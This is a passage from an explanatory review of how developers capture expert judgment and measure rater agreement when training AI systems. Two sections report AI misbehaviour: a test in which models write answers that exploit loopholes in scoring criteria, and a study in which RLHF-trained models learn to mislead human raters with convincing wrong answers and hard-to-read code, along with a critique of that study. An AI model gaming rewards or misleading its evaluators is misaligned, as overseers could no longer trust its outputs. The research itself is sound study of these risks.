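The remainder also contains whatever the expert knows that the model cannot represent, such as a cue nobody recorded or two symptoms that matter only together. Goldberg found signs that his psychologists had some valid knowledge of this kind, but evidently not enough to make up for their inconsistency. Replacing a nurse's judgment with a weighted sum of a baby's recorded temperatures would probably discard more valid knowledge, because she also notices the baby's colour.

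The graduate admissions result is a little unfair to the judges. Only enrolled students could receive later ratings, so the data left out most of the applicants the admissions committee had thought weakest. This lowers the committee's correlation in particular.

Even so, the last two columns cast doubt on the idea that a fitted model has extracted an expert's hidden skill. Random weights did about as well as the psychologists' own, and equal weights did better in both tasks. The improvement therefore seems to have come mostly from adding up sensible cues consistently. The experts probably contributed mainly by knowing which cues to include and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. A fitted model also reproduces the expert's consistent mistakes.

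### Turning choices into written principles

Policy capturing needs someone to list the cues in advance, and a chatbot's answer doesn't come with one. One solution reverses constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a language model judges answers by a written list of principles (a constitution). In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues start with people's choices between pairs of answers and search for a short list of principles that lets a model reconstruct those choices.

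Suppose a doctor has made 65 such choices. The program shows a language model one pair at a time, with her choice, and asks for several principles that could explain it, such as "select the answer that says what to do first". This produces hundreds of principles, many nearly identical. The program converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups similar principles, and picks one at random from each group.

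The program then tests each remaining principle on every pair, and the model classifies the principle as favouring the first answer, favouring the second or not applying. If a principle applies to 40 of the 65 pairs and matches the doctor's choice on 28 of them, its score is 28 matches minus 12 mismatches, or 16. The program discards principles with negative scores, ranks the rest by score and keeps the top few.

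It also discards any principle that applies to fewer than 10% of the pairs, to avoid overly specific rules. This threshold could easily remove expert knowledge. For example, it would discard a principle about a rare drug interaction that applied to six of the 65 pairs (9%) and was right every time.

Findeis and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs of chatbot answers that four people had each judged. They derived principles from 65 pairs and used them to predict the choices in 65 others. With the original choices, GPT-4o did about as well without the principles as with them, because its judgments already matched most people's preferences. The researchers therefore reversed every choice, so that the rejected answer counted as the preferred one. GPT-4o then agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without the principles and 66% with them. When the researchers used 324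 pairs to derive the principles and 324 to test them, agreement was 34% without the principles and 61% with them.

The reversed test is good evidence that the principles contained information from the choices. But reversing ordinary taste is a simple change that a few principles can describe, while an expert may differ from the model in many small ways.

The method can also reveal criteria that few raters would admit to. In a larger analysis, raters showed a weak preference for the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". That criterion correctly predicted about 57% of choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and about 58% in PRISM, a set of judgments from people in many countries.

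### Finding the features that separate answers

A language model that explains one pair of answers at a time may mention only reasons that people commonly give. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) look for recurring differences between answers before asking a model to name them. They convert each answer into a list of numbers and subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild this difference from 32 features, using about four for each pair. A feature might represent emojis or a refusal to answer.

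GPT-5 writes a short description of each feature from five pairs in which the feature is strong. Another model uses the description to pick the answer with more of the feature in each of up to 300 new pairs, and the researchers drop descriptions that fail this check. They then fit a statistical model that predicts people's choices from each feature while holding the difference in length between the answers constant. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19 points.

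Across several datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and a reward model averaged 0.766, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The features therefore recovered about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The remaining third is a rough estimate of the articulability gap, the part of shared preference that a model trained on the judgments predicts but written criteria do not.

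But this estimate is weak evidence about expert judgment. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because the numbers they used are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. The method might find that a lawyer likes short paragraphs but miss that she rejects answers citing overturned cases.

The first part of the method needs no human judgments. Participants in PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. In PRISM, which used answers from 21 models, the answers differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four deliberately varied answers to each question, and these differed more in content. A developer who wants to learn how cardiologists weigh two treatments could check that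 the answers differ on treatment before paying anyone to compare them.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies a similar technique inside a reward model. GPT-4o describes each feature based on the texts that activate it, and the researchers sort the features by whether they go with or against human preference. One feature responded to ethical matters such as privacy, and another to structured analysis such as calculations. Developers can then partly see why a reward model scores an answer highly, although a description based on a few texts may miss some of what activates a feature.

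### Criteria that are too general

A principle derived from an expert's choices can describe them accurately but be too general to distinguish her from other experts. For example, "Prefer the more helpful answer" would fit most raters on most tasks. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, tested for this problem by checking whether criteria applied more often to requests from the dataset they came from than to requests from elsewhere. Criteria from Inverse Constitutional AI applied 4.6 percentage points less often to requests from their own dataset than to requests from elsewhere. Another method, Auto-Rubric, produced criteria that were too narrow, applying on average to only 3% of requests.

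Roy and colleagues measured this only on the UltraFeedback dataset, whose preferences came from an AI model, so the result is a reason for caution about the methods but not evidence about human experts.

PReMISE also introduces a method of the same name, which asks a model for 5 to 15 differences between the two answers in each of 1,000 pairs, then repeatedly merges similar ones. For UltraFeedback, this reduced 3,151 candidate criteria to 20. At first the method favoured criteria on which the two answers often differed, even if people didn't care about the difference. For instance, answers can differ in length in many pairs even when people choose the longer one only half the time. When the researchers kept only criteria that usually favoured the chosen answer, a model using them correctly predicted 68.6% of choices in new pairs, up from 65.0%.

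A comparison in the paper casts doubt on how much any of these methods learned from people's choices. AgentEval scored 68.2% by writing criteria from a description of the task, without using any preferences. The four competing methods that used preferences scored between 67.5% and 68.7%. With the smallest of the three models that Roy and colleagues tested as judges, the improved PReMISE criteria did worse than no criteria. The derived criteria may therefore mostly restate what a capable language model can already predict about people's preferences.

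A criterion that predicts choices also isn't necessarily safe to use as a reward. Roy and colleagues had one model try to write answers that would score highly on a criterion while defeating its purpose. Another model judged that 46.4% of these attempts succeeded with the original PReMISE criteria. Rewriting the criteria reduced this to 36.0%. A system trained on such criteria may find the same loopholes.

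### Tutoring guidance from experts' replies

In a tutoring experiment, Cho and colleagues tested inferred guidance by measuring how well others performed with it. GPT-4o wrote this guidance based on 320 real conversations with pupils in the first five years of American primary school, each including an expert's reply to the pupil's mistake.

The interview framework drew on four expert tutors and had three steps, each with a list of options: identifying the type of error, choosing a strategy and deciding the intention behind it. GPT-4o's guide had eight steps, including acknowledging the pupil's effort, asking questions that help the pupil find the mistake and encouraging another attempt.

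In the first study, GPT-4o used each guide to reply to mistakes in 122 new conversations. In the second, 85 to 99 people with no experience tutoring mathematics used each guide to write five replies. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10, for usefulness and caring in both studies and for sounding human in the first. The table shows how much each guide raised the scores of GPT-4o's replies compared with no guide, and how far the novices' scores fell below the experts'.

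| Guidance | Gain in the model's replies | Novices' gap to experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.843 |
| Framework from expert interviews | 0.470 | 0.429 |
| GPT-4o's guide, written without conversations | 0.432 | 0.482 |
| GPT-4o's guide from conversations, limited to three steps | 0.623 | 0.463 |
| GPT-4o's guide from conversations, no limit | 0.716 | −0.088 |

The unrestricted guide drawn from conversations beat the interview framework by 0.246 points in the model's replies and by 0.517 points in narrowing the novices' gap. A guide that GPT-4o wrote without the conversations did no better than the interview framework, which suggests that GPT-4o learned something from the experts' replies when it had them.

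Most of what it learned seems to have been about tone. In the model's replies, its advantage over the interview framework was 0.448 points for caring, 0.119 for sounding human and 0.170 for usefulness, though the difference in usefulness could be chance. In the novices' replies, the advantage was 0.818 points for caring, with no clear difference in usefulness. About 60% of the novices' replies with this guide opened with a phrase such as "Good try", compared with about 40% with a guide that GPT-4o wrote without conversations. The interview framework listed encouraging the pupil as just one of many options, and it reads more like a scheme for classifying replies than advice for a beginner, so presentation may explain some of the difference.

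Cho and colleagues also gave GPT-4o two sets of general teaching tips from American college and university web pages. Its replies scored about as well overall as with the guide from conversations, which makes the guide's result less impressive. One set of tips produced more caring replies than the guide did, so a developer who wanted only kinder replies could have used a free web page. The guide scored higher for usefulness, by 0.404 and 0.603 points, which is better evidence that it contained something specific to mathematics.

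A further problem is that GPT-4o did the scoring. Its own replies scored 0.675 points higher than the experts' when it had the best guide, and only about 0.04 points lower when it had none. The guide may have helped it apply good practice more consistently than the experts did, just as Goldberg's models were more consistent than his psychologists. GPT-4o may also simply prefer the way language models write. Nobody measured whether pupils learned more.

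To check GPT-4o's scores, Cho and colleagues asked eight student tutors, with almost three years' experience on average, to rate a sample of 40 replies. Their ratings had a rank correlation with GPT-4o's of 0.71 overall, 0.79 for caring and 0.54 for usefulness, so GPT-4o's scores are reasonable for tone but less reliable for judging whether a reply would help a pupil. The main results also held when xAI's Grok 4 Fast did the scoring.

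When the researchers repeated the first study with two newer Claude models, the guides from conversations again beat the interview framework, but not the guides that Claude had written without reading any conversations. A stronger model may have already learned most of what it could get from these replies. The newer models' training data might also have included the conversations, which were published before that data's cutoff. An older, weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, wrote guides that did worse than the interview framework.

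### Telling a recovered criterion from a plausible story

Language models are good at writing plausible reasons, so a convincing list of criteria is weak evidence that an expert uses them. The first requirement is that the criteria predict the expert's judgments on cases the model did not see when it wrote them. If a developer tests 400 worthless criteria on 65 pairs, and each criterion has a 50% chance of being right on any pair, about nine will be right on at least 41 pairs (63%) by luck. On new pairs, those nine will be right only about half the time.

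When Findeis and colleagues skipped testing and filtering their candidate principles, agreement fell on every dataset they tried, and the principles did no better than guessing on reversed preferences. They also derived separate principles for two users from only 9 and 12 choices. These principles fitted the users' choices, but there were too few choices to set any aside for a test, so the principles may not describe either user's lasting preferences.

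Predicting an expert's choices on new cases doesn't show that the inferred criteria capture her expertise, because a model can often predict those choices from general knowledge. A developer can check this by having the same model write criteria from a description of the task alone. If these criteria predict her choices equally well, as AgentEval's roughly did for ordinary raters, the test provides no evidence that her judgments added anything. The most informative cases are those in which she disagrees with the model or with less experienced colleagues.

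Experts may also recognise criteria they could not have stated. In 1989 Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty reported that many students could pick out their own fitted weights from a set that included other people's. But asking an expert whether a criterion sounds right is a poor test, since people readily defend choices they never made. It is better to mix her list of criteria with lists derived from other experts and ask her to pick out her own. If ten doctors each guessed among five lists, about two would pick their own, and the chance of six or more doing so would be less than 1%.

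None of the studies of written criteria asked the experts this question. Movva and colleagues came closest by comparing their features with the reasons raters had written for 5,000 choices. About 60% of the reasons matched at least one feature active in the pair being judged, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. This comparison shows that the method finds things people mention, but it cannot confirm a criterion that people use without knowing it.

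Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their principles may not be the ones people used, and that several lists may fit the same choices equally well. Suppose a doctor's choices suggest that she prefers answers that give a time limit, such as "call back if the pain lasts more than an hour", but she says this has never mattered to her. She may be wrong, or answers with time limits may also tend to be more specific in other ways. Changing only the time limit in an answer can separate the two explanations. If her choices change with it, the time limit is one of her criteria, even though she doesn't recognise it.

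## How good the raters are and how to tell

Developers can count a rater's mistakes on items with known answers, but they mostly hire experts to judge items with no known answer. They therefore often have several people judge the same item and measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often the raters give the same judgment or how close their judgments are.

### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters make the same choice. If two doctors compare 100 pairs of chatbot answers and choose the same one in 73 pairs, their agreement is 73%. Two doctors who tossed coins would still agree on about 50 pairs. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

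κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. Here κ = (0.73 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.46.

The same percentage agreement is less impressive when one answer is much more common, because raters then agree more often by chance. HealthBench's physicians chose "met" so often that chance agreement was about 65%, so 73% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.24. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the majority vote of three language models matched the majority vote of three experts 69.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.30.

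For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the proportion of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the items:

ICC = V(items) / (V(items) + V(raters) + V(error)),

where V(raters) is the variance due to some raters being more severe than others, and V(error) is everything left over. If the three variances are 2, 1 and 1, the ICC is 0.5. Another version ignores severity and asks only whether raters order the items consistently, which here gives 2/(2 + 1) = 0.67. The choice can matter a lot. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) compared safety scores from OpenAI's o4-mini with experts' scores and found an ICC of 0.26 for consistency but only 0.12 for absolute agreement.

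An ICC also depends on which items the raters see. If all the answers are about equally good, V(items) is small and the ICC will be low even when the raters' scores are close together.

### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose one answer in each pair is truly better, each rater picks it with probability p, and raters' errors are independent. Two raters then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 73% implies p is about 0.84, so each rater is right more often than the kappa of 0.46 might suggest. A majority vote of three raters is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 93%.

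This calculation fails if raters make the same mistakes. Suppose the worse answer is more fluent in 20 of 100 pairs, and each rater picks the better answer in those pairs only 16% of the time. The raters still agree on 73% of those pairs, but usually on the wrong answer.

| | 80 ordinary pairs | 20 misleading pairs | All 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| One rater is right | 84% | 16% | 70% |
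| The majority of three is right | 93% | 7% | 76% |
| The majority of a very large group is right | 100% | 0% | 80% |

The developer cannot tell from the agreement figures whether any pairs are misleading. Hiring more raters brings the majority's accuracy closer to 80% but never above it.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's summary models, allows a partial check of whether raters' errors are independent. Its labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time. On pairs that several people had judged, taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If errors were independent and the researchers were as accurate as the labellers, we would expect about 78%. But this match doesn't rule out shared errors, because the prediction would also be 78% if the researchers were misled by the same summaries as the labellers.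 Finding shared errors requires a standard that doesn't depend on the same kind of judgment, such as a patient's later test results.

### How much raters agree

The non-specialist contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models from OpenAI and other companies on professional work from 44 occupations. People with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks. Other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work, taking over an hour per comparison, and agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. An automated grader agreed with them 65.7% of the time. These figures are not quite comparable with InstructGPT's because graders could call a tie, and a tie against a win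 counted as half an agreement.

Agreement also varied by model. It was highest for weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's, so we should expect it to fall as models improve, even if the graders are just as careful. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge, so their figure may not apply to those tasks.

More recent results vary widely:

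- Experts comparing AI-written literature reviews had an agreement of 0.861 on overall usefulness in *LitReview Arena* (2026).
- Two experts judging emotional-support replies for *What Users Cannot See* (2026) had a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, of 0.80 for how far a reply soothed the user but only 0.40 for how far it endorsed the user.
- In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), only 46.7% of pairs of human scores were within ten percentage points of each other. This comes from three people grading ten answers, so it represents 14 pairs out of 30.
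- Sixteen experts in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) had an average rank correlation of just 0.158.

The last of these papers also found that a language model agreed with the experts' average much more closely than the experts agreed with each other. The comparison is unfair, because averaging 16 people's scores cancels out many of their individual quirks. If rank correlations behave like ordinary ones, a single expert's scores would correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the other 15, more than twice the correlation between two individual experts.

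Very high agreement can also come from how researchers set up the task. For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked labels that a model had assigned to 25 records of AI research. They agreed with the model 95.7% of the time and with each other 92.6% of the time. If the labels were yes-or-no decisions, each expert rejected about 4.3% of them on average, and any two experts rejected the same label only about 0.6% of the time. Most of their agreement therefore came from accepting the model's labels.

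### Experts and crowd workers

A crowd of ordinary online workers can sometimes replace an expert. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowd workers labelled hate speech in German TikTok posts, and an expert labelled 120 of the same posts without seeing the workers' labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them (κ = 0.73). The expert's average kappa with individual workers was 0.65, while the workers' average kappa with each other was only 0.47. We would expect this pattern if the workers shared the expert's view but made scattered mistakes, many of which a majority vote removes.

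Crowd workers did worse in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), where they had to apply written definitions to texts. They agreed with the study's human coders consistently less than the coders agreed with each other, and less than language models agreed with the coders.

Recognising hate speech draws on knowledge that most fluent speakers of a language have. Applying unfamiliar definitions takes training, and judging a drug dose takes knowledge that most people lack. If none of 100 lay raters knows the safe dose, taking a majority vote will not identify it. In the comparison of assertive and cautious answers, online workers also overlooked more factual errors when the writing was confident. A developer should therefore pay for experts when only they can see the important difference between two answers, and can often use a crowd to judge tone and clarity.

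Experts can also pass some of their knowledge to other raters through criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes criteria, developed with psychologists and psychiatrists, for how a chatbot should answer a user who shows signs of psychosis. Non-specialist raters who used these criteria reached substantial agreement with one another, but this doesn't show that they judged the answers as a psychiatrist would.

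### When experts disagree for a reason

Psychiatrists agreed poorly with one another in a related test. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists train together for 90 minutes and then score 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health, rating each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation (ICC), ranged from 0.087 for how well the chatbot made its limits clear to 0.295 for active listening. Values below 0.40 are poor by a common guideline.

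Experts can disagree without being careless, as they did when scoring how clearly a chatbot's answers stated its limits. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Expert C later explained that an answer earned a high score only if it reminded the user that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Expert C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that Expert A gave a 4. An average of 3 would represent neither view, and hiring 50 more psychiatrists would only show how common each view is. The developer has to decide whether the chatbot should give the reminder.

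Jafari and colleagues go further and attribute the psychiatrists' disagreements to three clinical philosophies, one focused on avoiding harm, one on keeping the patient engaged and one on respecting cultural context. The evidence for this is weaker, because each philosophy was represented by one psychiatrist, who described it in an interview after finishing the scoring, and people's explanations of their past judgments can be plausible but wrong. Jafari and colleagues also describe their two harm scales inconsistently, stating first that 5 is the best score on every scale and later that higher harm scores mean more harm. It is therefore unclear whether Expert C, who gave the highest scores on both, thought the answers were more dangerous or safer than the other psychiatrists did.

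Raters disagreed slightly more about answers that might reinforce hallucinations than about answers that might support suicidal thoughts, despite the paper's claim that disagreement was greatest for suicide and self-harm. The average deviation between raters was 0.602 points for hallucinations and 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.461 for answers about ADHD.

The psychiatrists scored each answer only once, so nobody can tell how much of their disagreement was noise. An expert can judge the same thing differently the second time. In a study Stein Grimstad and Magne Jørgensen reported in 2007, seven experienced software professionals estimated how long 60 tasks would take, including six that they estimated twice. A professional's two estimates for the same task differed by 71% on average.

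### Combining ratings

A developer can estimate how reliable each rater is and weight their votes accordingly. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979, with an example in which anaesthetists assessed patients before surgery. The method starts by treating the majority's answer as the probable truth for each item. It then estimates how often each rater gives each answer when the truth is, say, "unsafe". Weighting the votes by these rates changes some of the probable truths, so the method repeats both steps until the results settle.

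Suppose the program estimates that rater A is right 90% of the time and raters B and C are each right 60% of the time. If A calls an answer safe while B and C call it unsafe, and both are equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of "safe" are

(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4 to 1.

The program therefore favors A. It can also correct for a consistently harsh rater, because it learns that an "unsafe" rating from her is weaker evidence than one from other raters.

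The method assumes that each item has one true answer, that a rater's error rates are the same for all items with the same true answer, and that raters make their errors independently. When two schools of practice disagree, it tends to treat the larger one as accurate and the smaller one as mistaken, and the final labels don't show the dispute.

Shared errors can cause a worse problem. Suppose four lawyers keep approving well-written arguments, while a fifth objects that some of them rely on overturned cases. The program will count her objections as errors and give her less weight on later items, even though she is right. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping every rater's answers and having someone investigate the items on which a usually careful expert disagrees with all the others.

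### What lowers the quality of ratings

Even willing raters find it hard to read a long passage under a time limit. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage was correct, with a model arguing for one of them. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, so someone reading at 250 words a minute could cover only about a fifth of an average passage.

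Reinforcement learning made people accept more wrong answers, and it also raised the overall share of wrong judgments on the passages, from 42.9% to 58.5% with one reward model and from 40.8% to 48.2% with another. Guessing would be wrong half the time. For computer programs, which raters had ten minutes to check, the share rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Raters worked at least as hard on the trained model's output, using the full three minutes on the passages and running slightly more tests on the programs. But the trained model's incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed the tests that raters wrote.

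Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems with how Wen and colleagues had trained the models. The code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and the reward model never saw the passages. Training could therefore reward an argument only for sounding right. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they no longer saw reward rise while accuracy fell.

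They did not repeat the tests on people. Wen and colleagues' results are still good evidence that raters struggle with text a system has learned to make convincing, but poor evidence of how often ordinary training produces such text.

Higher pay alone may not improve ratings. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found in 2009 that paying online workers more made them do more work, but not better work. Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues reported in 2015 that bonuses for accuracy improved work such as proofreading, where extra effort helps. But a developer can pay for accuracy only on items whose answers are known. Neither experiment used professionals hired for their expertise.

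Some raters also hand the work to a language model. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of online workers used one when asked to summarise medical abstracts. Their sample was small, and people may be less tempted to use a model when choosing between two answers than when writing a summary. If an expert does use one, the developer gets the model's output instead of the tacit knowledge it paid for.

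Contractors' accounts suggest that working conditions may make these problems worse. In 2026 the news outlet Bianet interviewed a communications specialist it calls Victoria, who said her client had sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. She said that the rubrics kept changing, team leaders rarely answered questions, and colleagues feared that one badly rated task could lose them the job. A rater in that position has good reason to submit a quick, conventional score. But this is one worker's testimony, and nobody compared the quality of her ratings before and after the changes. Another contractor told Bianet that he had worked with strong team leaders for two years before his project ended without notice.

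### Errors in expert-made tests

Experts also make mistakes in material with a definite right answer. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the full review led Epoch AI to correct 135 problems and remove 12 on 12 June, a total of 42% of the original 350.

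SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real faults in software. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later review, in which at least six engineers checked each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws, so about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, had flaws that survived the original review. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole set, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing.

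In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests rejected correct solutions for lacking details that the problem description never mentioned. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name found only in the original programmer's solution. This is relational tacit knowledge, since the programmer could easily have stated the name but had no reason to. The reviewers may have missed such flaws because, unlike the model, they could see what the tests required.

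The number of errors found in an expert-made test depends on who checks it. OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a program flagged 286 of the 731 tasks for review. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, which identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the full set). Engineers who reviewed the same 286 found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI put the overall share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post, reports an independent audit of the whole set that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

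### What improves ratings

Developers commonly screen raters by comparing their answers with the researchers' own. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that some projects then select the best performers as "super raters". The evidence that this helps is thin. InstructGPT's screened contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3%. In the summary project, leaving out workers who agreed less with the researchers did not help either. Screening can catch people who click at random or lack basic knowledge, but it can also exclude an expert who sees something the researchers missed.

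The effect of training raters and answering their questions is hard to isolate, though both seem sensible. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the summary project gave labellers detailed instructions, regular feedback and direct access to the researchers, and the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The project had no comparison group without this support. Agreement was poor after Jafari and colleagues' 90-minute session, but it might have been worse without it.

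The evidence for discussion is stronger when experts can point to what they saw. In 2018 Jonathan Krause and colleagues at Google had retina specialists grade photographs of diabetic patients' eyes and discuss their disagreements until they reached a consensus. When the consensus differed from the majority vote, the most common reason was that the majority had missed a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. One specialist could show it to the others, which a vote does not allow. Discussion is less likely to help with a feeling that nobody can point to, and a colleague may win the argument through confidence or seniority. The developer should therefore record each expert's judgment before the discussion starts.

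Repeating some items shows which raters are inconsistent and which have a settled view. This doesn't improve a rating by itself, but the developer can then average several of an inconsistent rater's judgments or give her fewer items a day.

A language model's critiques can help raters find errors they would otherwise miss. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had critiques from a model. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, found that models caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did, but sometimes described bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did alone.

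A critique can also replace the expert's judgment instead of improving it. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, engineers formed their own view of each task before seeing the AI's analysis. The experts who checked ready-made labels of AI research did not have this safeguard. The order is especially important for tacit knowledge, because a persuasive written argument can easily override an impression the expert cannot defend.

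### Agreement and tacit knowledge

The easiest way to raise agreement is to ask for judgments that need less expertise. Lawyers will agree almost perfectly on how many citations a brief contains, but they may disagree about whether it would persuade a judge. PRBench's rule that most readers should agree on whether an answer meets a criterion has a similar effect. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) found that sharing a rubric's structure accounted for 62% of the agreement among AI judges, and that the judges were least consistent about the best answers.

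Raters can also agree because they rely on the same superficial cue. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), one model's choices between replies to hate speech had an average kappa of 0.390 with those of 11 other models but only 0.107 with those of experts. In *LitReview Arena*, two AI judges agreed with each other more than 70% of the time even on qualities where they matched the experts poorly. The researchers suspect that both judges favoured fluent, well-formatted writing. People who all learned to score from the same examples could develop a similar habit.

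Low agreement among raters can hide real skill. If only one nurse in five notices that a baby's colour is slightly off, her ratings will disagree with her colleagues' on exactly the cases where she knows more. A developer could test for such skill by showing experienced and newly qualified nurses the same videos and records of babies whose later blood test results are known. If the experienced nurses, however often they agree with one another, predict infections better, their ratings contain knowledge that the newer nurses lack. Training one model on each group's ratings and testing both on new babies would show how much of that knowledge the model trained on the experienced nurses' ratings had learned.
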